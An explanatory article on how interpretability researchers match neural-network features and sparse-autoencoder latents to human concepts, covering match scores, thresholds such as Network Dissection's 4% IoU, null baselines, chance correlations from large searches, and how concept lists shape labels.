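# Confirmation bias when matching learned features to expected concepts

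## Features, concepts and how a match is declared

Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, learn from examples how to turn an input into an output. Their designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so the finished system is a long chain of arithmetic whose parts are unlabeled. The field of interpretability tries to work out what those parts do. One of its most common findings is that a model represents a concept people already have, such as dogs, sarcasm or lying. To show this, researchers compare some quantity inside the network with the places where the concept occurs, and they declare a match when the two agree well enough.

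Someone who expects to find a concept can declare a match too easily by accepting loose agreement, comparing only against concepts they thought of beforehand, or writing the description after seeing the examples that suggested it. Such errors matter most where people rely on the findings for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical team that inspects 1,000 features chosen for their apparent link to malice, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could have missed a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-looking description.

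### Activations, directions and probes

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is one position in that list. If one neuron in a language model has high activations on passages about dogs and cats, somebody will soon call it the "pets neuron".

Many neurons are hard to name after a single concept because they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. The usual explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, since mixed neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Whatever the cause, researchers now often look for directions instead. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results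 gives one number per input, just as a neuron does.

In general use, a "feature" is any internal quantity that someone proposes as meaningful, such as a neuron or a direction. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The looser sense is safer when the question is whether a match is real, because calling something a feature in the strict sense already assumes that it matches a concept.

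A researcher can find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. For example, the researcher collects passages with and without pets, records the activations on each, and fits weights that separate the two groups. The researcher has to choose the concept before training the probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept to begin with. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. If x is the list of activations on some input, the SAE approximates it as

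x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b

where dⱼ is the j-th direction in the dictionary, zⱼ is how active that direction is on this input, and b is a constant offset. Each entry, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. The standard training objective adds two penalties:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Designers also usually fix every dⱼ at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening every dⱼ, without making fewer latents active. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

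Neither pets nor any other concept appears in this objective, so the names have to come from somewhere else. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe the usual automated method in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a label, and then uses the label to predict the latent's activation on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the automated labelling score. As Ronge and colleagues point out, the label therefore depends only on what activates the latent, not on what the latent does to the model's behaviour.

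An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random start of training. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining on the same data from a different start often reproduces fewer than half of the latents, although frequent and semantically clear ones tend to come back.

### The steps of a match

In the pets neuron example, a researcher first chooses data, say 10,000 passages of text. This choice limits what the analysis can reveal. If the passages don't mention wolves or foxes, a neuron for pets and a neuron for furry animals look the same.

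Matching also requires a list of concepts and a way to mark where each one occurs. *Network Dissection*, an influential method for image models, used images in which annotators had outlined each object pixel by pixel. This is expensive, and a later method, CLIP-Dissect, replaced the annotations with a model that relates images to text. As *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) explains, this separates the concept list from the images, so researchers can pair any list of words with any set of images.

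The next choice is a match score. Say that 1,000 of the passages mention a pet, that the neuron is active on 800 passages, and that 600 passages fall in both groups. Three scores are in common use:

- Selectivity, the share of the neuron's activations at which a pet is present, is 600 out of 800, or 75%.
- Coverage, the share of pet passages on which the neuron is active, is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.
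- Intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap by everything in either group, is 600 out of 1,200, or 50%. *Network Dissection* used this one, on areas of images.

All three are correct, but a paper that printed only the first would make the neuron sound much more like a pets neuron than one that printed only the last. The researcher also has to set a tolerance, which is how far short of perfect agreement a score can fall and still count as a match.

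The feature is then given the best-scoring label on the list, so it may be called "pets" even if "domestic mammals", which nobody thought to include, would have scored higher. Readers usually see only the label and a few passages with the highest activations. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that displays of this kind invite three assumptions: that the examples are typical of the neuron, that the neuron handles a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how the first assumption can fail. A neuron responds to images of random static, yet a method that constructs its "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square.

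### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

Confirmation bias is a tendency to gather evidence for what one already expects, typically by stressing or seeking support and by dismissing, or never seeking, evidence against it. This follows the American Psychological Association's definition, quoted in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023). The psychologist Peter Wason first described the bias in 1960. In the pets case, the researcher reads the twenty top passages, sees a pet in every one, and stops. The researcher never checks the 400 pet passages that did not activate the neuron (perhaps about goldfish and tortoises) or the 200 passages without a pet that did.

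Cinà and colleagues describe a clinician who uses an image model to diagnose metabolic disorders and sees that its explanations highlight fat in the liver. The clinician recognises fatty liver as a known condition and may assume that the model does too. Leavitt and Morcos compare this sort of visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people read their own ideas into inkblots.

False matches also have causes other than confirmation bias, and these need different remedies. Chance alone will produce matches if there are enough comparisons. With 5,000 neurons and 1,000 concepts there are five million pairs, and if each pair has one chance in 100,000 of passing by luck, about fifty will pass. A researcher with no expectations would get the same fifty, so the remedy is statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Neuroscientists learned the need for this from a brain scan of a dead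 salmon, which appeared to show activity before correction.

Some methods return a plausible answer whatever they are given. The best-documented case is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Leavitt and Morcos recount how Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reset all of a model's learned parameters and found that many saliency methods drew nearly the same maps as before. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. People notice edges, so the maps looked right. Confirmation bias helps explain why people accepted them, but the methods themselves were flawed, and running them on a model with reset parameters reveals the flaw.

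An explanation can also fit the data, survive correction and still misdescribe the computation. Barez and colleagues describe this as a gap between plausibility and faithfulness, since a feature may have a coherent human interpretation but play no causal part in what the model does next. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, similarly distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the reader. Only an experiment on the model can detect such a misdescription, however carefully someone reads the examples.

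### What "the model represents pets" can mean

The sentence can carry at least six claims, each needing its own evidence.

- *Pets can be decoded.* A probe predicts from the activations whether a passage mentions a pet. Barez and colleagues note that the information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer drawing on it, and that the probe may be relying on a correlate such as the word "vet".
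- *The neuron responds to pets.* Its activation is high on pet passages, which coverage measures.
- *It responds only to pets.* Selectivity measures this, and top examples cannot establish it, because they come from one end of the range. Ronge and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic conceding that their SAE latents may hide further meanings at low activations.
- *Training produced the match.* Activations in a network with random weights also vary with the input, and some of them will track pets by accident. Supporting this claim takes a null baseline, here the same analysis on an untrained copy.
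- *The model uses the feature.* This needs an intervention, such as removing the feature and watching the behaviour. For a direction w, the standard removal replaces the activations h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which deletes the part of h that lies along w.
- *The feature coincides with the human concept.* It would have to follow people's judgements on hard cases too, such as a feral cat, a police dog or a hen with a name.

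The claim that a network uses a feature is wrong more often than the feature's label suggests. One study found a single neuron in a text model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos report that when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed this neuron, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. The network may still have been using the neuron, since it may hold the same information elsewhere.

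Raising a feature has the opposite weakness. Anthropic's researchers pushed a "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. This shows that the latent can affect the output at a strength it never reached in the recorded data, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strength. Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of steering on the openly available model Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic effect but found that it was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

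Ronge and colleagues take their working definition of representation from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. Requiring both makes this definition stricter than the standard used for most labels, but it still accepts features that are broader than the concept. A neuron for animals in general would count as a pets neuron, because it would activate on every cat and dog, and removing it would disturb how the model handles them.

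### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos proposed dealing with such looseness before the experiment starts. Their example is a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to some feature of the input. The weakest version is that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because nobody has said what would be true if they were not the foundation. A slightly better version predicts that selective neurons should exist if selectivity matters. This could be false, but it sets no baseline for how many would appear by chance, and such neurons might exist without mattering.

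The third version makes a causal claim. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. The strong version also predicts the size of the effect and tests a rival explanation. For pets, it predicts that removing a pet-selective neuron should hurt performance on passages about pets in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing a pets direction should do more damage than removing single neurons, so the results could favor either explanation.

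Leavitt and Morcos say that this design separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems too generous, because both experiments remove activity, and Leavitt and Morcos themselves say that removing single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient. In earlier work, they avoided this problem by training image networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between classes of image. The networks largely worked without it, and some performed better. Results on language are less one-sided. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing units selective for linguistic properties did more harm than removing less selective ones.

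Cinà and colleagues turned the same idea into a procedure called testing for semantic match. It applies to feature attribution methods, which divide the credit for a prediction among parts of the input. The user writes a hypothesis in the form "if A, then B", where A defines the cases it covers and B describes what the explanation should look like. Two metrics then measure the match. Coherence is the median distance between the explanations and a reference explanation that satisfies the hypothesis, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well that distance separates the cases that satisfy the hypothesis from those that do not, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

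Cinà and colleagues tested the procedure on four datasets with one attribution method, SHAP. The most informative result came from synthetic images in which a network judged whether a red shape was big or small relative to its neighbours. The network was right 91.5% of the time, so a user might well have assumed that it was comparing shapes. The red shape, the biggest shape and the smallest shape determine the correct answer, but together they tended to receive less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations. On question answering, the procedure also distinguished a model trained to favour the first sentence of a text from one without that bias.

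Researchers can still fall into the habits the procedure is meant to curb. On the only plain numerical dataset, the first median distance was a disappointing 0.20. The authors looked at the distribution and saw that an irrelevant variable was inflating the distances. They dropped it, and the median fell to 0.09 while the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Their reason was sound, but they made the change after seeing the result. They also say that the whole procedure depends on the attributions being faithful to the model.

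### What the experiments on people measured

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) provides the most data. It reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The studies covered four ways of explaining an image classifier. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps over the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of it to patches from training images. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The main images were of birds, and the researchers withheld the species names so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

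| Explanation method | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

In every case, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. In a harder task, they saw four predictions with their explanations and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. When the classifier had been right, scores ranged from 33.8% with ProtoTree to 71.2% with GradCAM. When it had been wrong, the GradCAM score fell to 26.4%.

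Kim and colleagues call the first result confirmation bias, but it fits the definition only loosely, because people with no view about a bird's species had little to confirm beyond a general expectation that the computer is right. The study also had no group that judged predictions without explanations; with the names withheld, such a group would have had no basis for judging. The study therefore shows that people accepted wrong predictions that came with explanations, but not how much of that acceptance the explanations caused.

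HIVE also tested lay users, who on average rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. There is little direct evidence about researchers. Cinà and colleagues describe empirical work on confirmation bias in explainable AI as scarce, and the two other studies they cite as finding it, one on risk assessment and one in the real estate industry, also concern people using a model's output. An interpretability researcher deciding whether a neuron is a pets neuron has more expertise than HIVE's participants but also more at stake in the answer, and it is hard to say which would affect the judgment more.

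Herman suggests how users' bias could spread to a research field even if each researcher were careful. People trust explanations that match their expectations, so methods that produce such explanations score well in user tests. High-scoring methods get published, and later researchers copy them. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment.

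## How close counts as a match

The pets neuron had an IoU of 50%, so whether a researcher reports that the model has a pets neuron depends on the threshold they choose. The neuron counts as a match at a threshold of 40% (a tolerance of 0.6) but not at 60% (a tolerance of 0.4). The best-known tolerance in the field is far looser than either.

### Network Dissection and the 4% threshold

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to count the human concepts that line up with single units of an image network. A unit here is one filter in a convolutional layer. Its output is a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each place in the image. For comparison they assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They scored each unit in five steps:

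1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the unit as "on" wherever it exceeds that level.
4. For each concept, compute the IoU of the "on" areas and the labelled areas over the whole dataset.
5. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

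Suppose the unit and the concept each cover an area A and overlap on an area x. The IoU is then x/(2A − x), which reaches 0.04 when x is about 0.077A. An overlap of about 8% of each area is therefore enough to reach 0.04, even if the other 92% of the unit's "on" area falls outside the concept.

The areas needn't be equal, and then the same score can describe very different units. IoU depends on selectivity and coverage in a fixed way:

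1/IoU = 1/selectivity + 1/coverage − 1

Two different units could therefore get the label "airplane" with an IoU of 0.04. One has a selectivity of 100% and a coverage of 4%, so it responds only to airplanes but misses nearly all of the airplane area. The other has a selectivity of 4% and a coverage of 100%, so it picks up every airplane along with much else.

Still, 0.04 is well above chance. If a unit is on at a share p of locations and the concept independently covers a share q, the expected IoU is pq/(p + q − pq). With both at 0.5%, that is 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold. Even for a larger concept, the expected IoU never exceeds p, which is 0.005 here. A unit that passes has therefore almost certainly picked up something related to the concept. But this is a weak test because it compares the unit only with noise, and a unit that detects pillows would also easily beat chance on "bed".

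The activation cut also limits how high the score can go, because the IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. A unit that is on at 0.5% of locations can score at most about 0.10 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if the unit is never on outside the concept. If the concept covers more than an eighth of the locations, the unit can't reach 0.04. These figures are approximate because the authors leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category. A low score can thus reflect the fixed 0.5% cut as well as a poor match.

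### Is 4% too low?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) calls the 4% IoU threshold "surprisingly low" and notes that Bau and colleagues never explained it. Even the best example units they displayed reached an IoU of only about 30%. In ResNet, which they rated the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold on any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit. Up to 37 units counted as airplane detectors.

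Freiesleben also objects that overlap does not show what a unit does. In follow-up work he cites, removing single units lowered performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would barely harm how well ResNet recognizes airplanes. That is a guess, because units may compensate for one another when only one is removed, so removing them all could do more harm than the single removals suggest.

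The missing explanation is a bigger problem than the 30% ceiling, which is less serious given the limit that the activation cut imposes. Bau and colleagues partly defended their threshold in 2017 by pointing out that changing it alters how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. This is a good reason to trust a statement like "ResNet has more detectors than AlexNet", but it doesn't support "unit 138 detects airplanes", which can be true at a threshold of 0.04 and false at 0.10.

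Bau and colleagues' rotation test is stronger evidence. They took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced the units with 256 random mixtures of them. This rotates the axes of the activation space without destroying information, since the next layer could undo the rotation. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did. They should have matched about as many if concepts lined up equally well with any direction.

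In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and again found a drop. To check that the rotated layer was still usable, they retrained the later layers, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

So the 0.04 threshold separates the network's own units from random mixtures, on average. But the mixtures still matched a fifth as many concepts, so passing the threshold doesn't show that any particular unit is special. Zhou and colleagues also found mixtures that looked convincing. For heads, the images that most activated one mixture appeared highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

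In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) worried that scores this small might be random and proposed a significance test for each label. Their method, INVERT, measures how often a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. A standard Mann–Whitney U test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the concept had no effect on the unit. In their example, a deliberately poor label got a p-value of 0.35, while the labels INVERT selected were all below 0.005.

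A significance test helps rule out noise, but it can't replace a tolerance. With 50,000 images, even a slight preference for a concept can be statistically significant. The p-value also describes a single comparison, whereas INVERT picks the best label from more than a thousand candidates, so the usual threshold of 0.05 is too lenient unless it is corrected for the search.

### Choosing the score

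The choice of score can matter as much as the threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a pets neuron and a dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three.

| Label | Selectivity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
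| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other concept. "Animal" ties with it on selectivity, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" and "cat" tie with it on coverage, because the neuron activates on every dog and every cat.

In the original, Oikarinen and colleagues name the selectivity column "recall" and the coverage column "precision", because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will activate. Many other papers treat the neuron as a prediction of when the concept is present, which swaps the two words. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), by the same three researchers in the same year, also uses "precision" for selectivity and "recall" for coverage. "High precision" in a paper may therefore mean that a neuron responds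 to little besides the concept, or that it responds to nearly every instance of it.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that any score should pass. The missing-labels test starts with a correct label and deletes half of the concept's occurrences at random, as if the label were "dog" instead of "pet". The extra-labels test adds random occurrences until there are twice as many, as if the label were "animal". To pass either test, a score had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real neurons, in eight vision and language settings, and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly.

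Only five of the 18 scores passed:

- IoU
- the F1 score, which combines selectivity S and coverage C as 2SC/(S + C)
- the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between activations and concept
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first
- AUPRC, which summarizes the trade-off between selectivity and coverage over all possible cuts.

Selectivity fell for 98.7% of real neurons when labels were missing, but for none when there were extra labels. This matters because people are measuring selectivity when they check whether a label fits the top examples. Bau and colleagues validated their labels this way, so a label that was much too broad would have passed. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, and in AlexNet's last convolutional layer they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

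Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron activates on one input in 1,000, the correct label has an accuracy (the share of inputs on which label and neuron agree) of 100%. A label that applies to those inputs and an equal number of others still has an accuracy of 99.9%, because on nearly all inputs the neuron is inactive and the label doesn't apply. IoU, however, falls from 1 to 0.5. Every score except selectivity passed the extra-labels test when concepts appeared in more than 10% of inputs, but SAE latents are rarely that active.

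How researchers sample the data can make even a good score unreliable. Correlation passed both tests on uniformly sampled inputs. But when half of the sample came from the neuron's highest activations, as is common in automated labelling, it detected extra labels for only 60% of real neurons. Oversampling high activations makes correlation more like selectivity.

INVERT has the opposite bias. Its score is a form of AUC that fails the missing-labels test, so it should favour labels that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues had found that, without restrictions, their method typically returned a single small class, and they had to set a minimum concept size to get broader labels.

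Passing both tests is a low bar, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran a harder comparison on neurons whose correct label was known, such as a classifier's outputs, and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1 both got 0.81, coverage got 0.80 despite failing a test, and selectivity got 0.67. These results don't show where to set the threshold, since Network Dissection used one of the five good scores and still had a tolerance of 0.96.

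### InterPLM and the domain rule

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, had to choose both a score and a tolerance for concepts that were much coarser than the features. They studied ESM-2, a language model that takes proteins as strings of amino acids. For each of its six layers, they trained an SAE that expanded 320 neurons into 10,420 latents (the figure in their results; their methods section gives 10,240, which is exactly 32 times 320). They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database whose annotations include binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains.

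They counted a match when the F1 score was above 0.5. For the ordinary F1, which equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), this corresponds to an IoU above one third. Network Dissection's threshold corresponds to an F1 of only 0.077.

Simon and Zou did not use the ordinary F1. One of their latents activates on two particular positions in a type of domain called tyrosine recombinase. Its selectivity was perfect on the 45 examples in the test set, but its coverage was 0.011 because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long and the latent is inactive on nearly all of them. Its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02, a clear failure, even though it activated in every one of the domains.

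They therefore redefined coverage as the share of *domains* in which the latent activates at least once, while still measuring selectivity per amino acid. For this latent, the change raises coverage from 0.011 to 1.0 and F1 from 0.02 to 1.0.

Under this rule, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept, and a layer's matches covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons in a layer matched, covering at most 15 concepts. Part of this difference comes from the number of attempts, since there are 32 times as many latents as neurons. In the best layers, about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matched.

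The domain rule makes high coverage easy to get. A latent that activates at random on 1% of amino acids has a 95% chance of hitting a domain of 300 amino acids at least once. But the rule leaves selectivity unchanged, which makes it reasonably safe against chance matches for rare concepts. If the domain makes up 1% of all amino acids, only about 1% of the random latent's activations will fall inside it, and its F1 will be about 0.02. However, a latent with full coverage needs a selectivity of only one third to pass, so two thirds of its activations can lie outside the concept.

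Under this tolerance, three latents in one cluster matched the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in a family of transport proteins. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that family. The other two respond to beta barrels more generally, so their label is too narrow. A threshold of 0.8 would have kept the first match and rejected the others.

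Loosening a rule like this is justified when the reason is how people recorded the concept. Swiss-Prot marks a whole domain even if a few positions are enough to identify it, so requiring activity at every position would penalize a latent for the database's coarseness. A researcher could make that argument before looking at any latent. The case for loosening the rule would be much weaker if the only reason were that too few latents passed. Simon and Zou present the rule as a response to finding latents that were much more specific than the annotations, but their reason doesn't depend on that finding.

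A match under the looser rule also needs a more modest label. For the recombinase latent, the evidence supports "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains". The shorter label "tyrosine recombinase domain" suggests that the latent tracks the domain's extent, which the original coverage of 0.011 rules out. Printing both coverage figures would let readers see the difference.

Apparent errors need similar care, because without a check, researchers could dismiss any false positive as a missing annotation. One latent activated strongly on a protein that Swiss-Prot had not marked as containing the expected motif, a short pattern called a Nudix box. Simon and Zou suspected a gap in Swiss-Prot and checked a second database, InterPro, which did list the motif.

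### The checks on InterPLM

To protect their result, Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins into a validation half and a test half. They counted a latent as matching a concept only if its F1 with that concept was above 0.5 in both halves.

For each pair of latent and concept, the researchers tried five activation thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of the latent's maximum) and kept the one with the highest F1. They also trained 20 SAEs per layer and picked the one whose latents best matched the concepts on part of the validation set. Each choice raises the validation scores. The test half corrects for this, as long as the researchers apply the same choices to it instead of choosing again.

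Threshold searches of this kind are common. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried eight activation thresholds for each concept and also kept the best F1. They tested on 5,000 proteins with the concept and 5,000 without it. On such a set, a latent that is active on every protein would have a selectivity of 50%, a coverage of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. That would clear InterPLM's threshold, even though the latent can't distinguish proteins with the concept from those without it. An F1 of 0.7 on balanced data is therefore much weaker evidence of a match than the same score on a rare concept, where such a latent would score much lower. This is less of a problem for Liu and colleagues' main purpose, which was to compare several kinds of SAE under the same procedure.

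Simon and Zou's other protection was a null baseline. They shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight and bias arrays, which destroys what the model has learned, then trained new SAEs and repeated the analysis. No latent matched any Swiss-Prot concept. They tried only six SAE settings per layer, against 20 for the real model, but it is very unlikely that the extra settings would have raised the count from zero to thousands. The shuffled model went through the same domain rule and threshold search, so this is good evidence that neither creates matches by itself.

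The shuffled model did, however, produce hundreds of latents that closely tracked individual types of amino acid. The type of amino acid is the model's input, and even a scrambled network passes some of it along, as researchers have also found with randomized language models. If the 433 concepts had included "glycine" or "leucine", the baseline would have had plenty of matches. Its score of zero therefore depends on which concepts were tested, and anyone who adds simpler ones needs to run the baseline again.

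### How many matches to expect by luck

In each layer, InterPLM compared 10,420 latents with 433 concepts, or about 4.5 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 passed by chance, there would be about 4,500 false matches, more than the number of matching latents Simon and Zou reported for any layer. Trying five thresholds could increase the number of false matches, but by less than fivefold, because the thresholds overlap. For example, an activation above 0.8 is also above 0.6.

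Retesting the matches on a second, independent set of data removes most of the flukes. If each fluke again has one chance in 1,000 of passing, only four or five of the 4,500 will pass twice, while most real matches will survive. Without a second set, the researcher would need a much stricter test. The chance of a false match would have to be below about one in 90 million per pair to expect fewer than 0.05 false matches among 4.5 million pairs.

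The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration. For correlations, statistical theory gives an actual figure. Say that a researcher has n examples and looks for the latent, among m of them, that correlates best with some concept. If none of the latents has anything to do with the concept, the best correlation will still be roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

This follows from a theorem in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) about the largest chance correlation in a big set of variables. When the variables are independent, n times the square of the largest correlation behaves like the largest of the squares of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum grows like 2 ln m.

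For an SAE with 73,728 latents and 200 examples, the formula gives a best chance correlation of 0.33. If a researcher searched all the latents and found a "deception latent" with a correlation of 0.33, the result would be no better than chance, although the same correlation would be highly significant for a latent chosen in advance. With 10,000 examples, the best chance correlation falls to 0.05. The formula gives slightly high values at these sizes (the typical maximum for 200 examples is nearer 0.31), but it is accurate enough for judging a result.

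The number of examples affects the chance figure far more than the number of latents does. With 10,000 examples, searching all 4.5 million InterPLM pairs instead of 73,728 would raise that figure only from 0.047 to 0.055. Researchers can use large dictionaries and long concept lists if they have enough data, but 200 passages are too few.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and SAEs strain most of them:

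- *The latents are independent of each other.* Many SAE latents overlap, which reduces the effective number of attempts and makes the formula too pessimistic. The effect may be modest. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, half of which had correlations of 0.8 with each other, and the distribution of the best chance correlation did not change much.
- *The examples are independent.* Words from the same passage are not, and neither are closely related proteins. A dataset of 10,000 words from 50 articles may be worth far fewer than 10,000 examples.
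- *Extreme activations are rare.* The theorem requires distributions without heavy tails, but an SAE latent may be zero on nearly every input and large on a handful. Suppose that a concept occurs in one of 200 passages, and that 1,000 latents are each active on exactly one passage at random. About five of them will land on the right passage and have a perfect correlation of 1.
- *The researcher picks a single latent.* Combining several raises the chance figure further. Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics, where a standard method chose 25 out of 47,292 gene measurements to predict the activity of another gene in 90 people. The fit had a correlation of 0.92, which sounds superb, but by the formula even the best single measurement would reach about 0.49 by luck.

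Yan and colleagues approached the search from the other side. They started with one feature and asked how much data it takes to choose the right label from a list. With probability 1 − δ, the measured score of every concept on a list of length L will be within

r = √(ln(2L/δ) / 2N)

of its true value. The concept that wins on the data is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. N is the number of examples that count towards the score. For accuracy, that is all of them. For selectivity it is only those on which the feature is active, for coverage only those with the concept, and for IoU those with either.

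With InterPLM's list of 433 concepts, a 95% guarantee and r = 0.05, N has to be about 2,000. Doubling the list to 866 concepts would add only about 140 examples. But if the feature or the concept appears in only one input in 1,000, collecting 2,000 useful examples takes two million inputs. The bound is a worst case, so smaller datasets often work. It also guarantees only the best label on the list, which may still be a bad one.

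Yan and colleagues also suggest a check for researchers without that much data. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, picks the best label again, and does this 100 times. If "pets" is picked 97 times, the label is stable. If "pets" is picked 40 times and "domestic mammals" 35 times, the researcher should report both.

Neither resampling nor held-out data can correct a bias that runs through the whole dataset. A neuron that responds to the word "vet" could still be mistaken for a pets neuron in both halves of the data. A random split can also put closely related proteins on both sides, so that the second test partly repeats the first. Testing on new images also doesn't make a threshold of 0.04 any stricter.

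## Concept lists drawn up in advance

A guarantee that a feature has the best label on a list is only as useful as the list. Bau and colleagues built theirs by combining five image datasets and merging the labels until each one corresponded to an English word. A patch annotated "left front cat leg", for example, was labelled "cat", "leg" and a colour. Zhou and colleagues add that the merging ignored positions such as "left", blocked 29 overly general synonyms (so "machine" couldn't stand for "car") and dropped labels with fewer than ten examples. These choices were reasonable, but they mean that a unit responding only to front legs can at best be labelled "leg".

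### How a list produces names

Imagine a list with three concepts, "boat", "guitar" and "rain", each present in 100 images of a larger set.

One neuron responds to wood. It is active on 300 images, including 60 of the guitar images and 40 of the boat images, which gives it an IoU of 0.18 with "guitar" and 0.11 with "boat". The best-match rule therefore labels it a guitar neuron. Its score is more than four times Network Dissection's threshold, but only a fifth of the images that activate it show guitars.

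Another neuron responds perfectly to loneliness, but loneliness isn't on the list, so no result can show this. If the lonely people in the images often stand in the rain, the method labels the neuron "rain". Otherwise, the neuron's score falls below the threshold and the method groups it with the units that match no listed concept, some of which turn out to track something real.

A third neuron responds to open water. Every boat in the image set is afloat and no other image shows water, so the neuron has an IoU of 1 with "boat". Only an image of a boat on a trailer or a lake without boats could show that the label is wrong.

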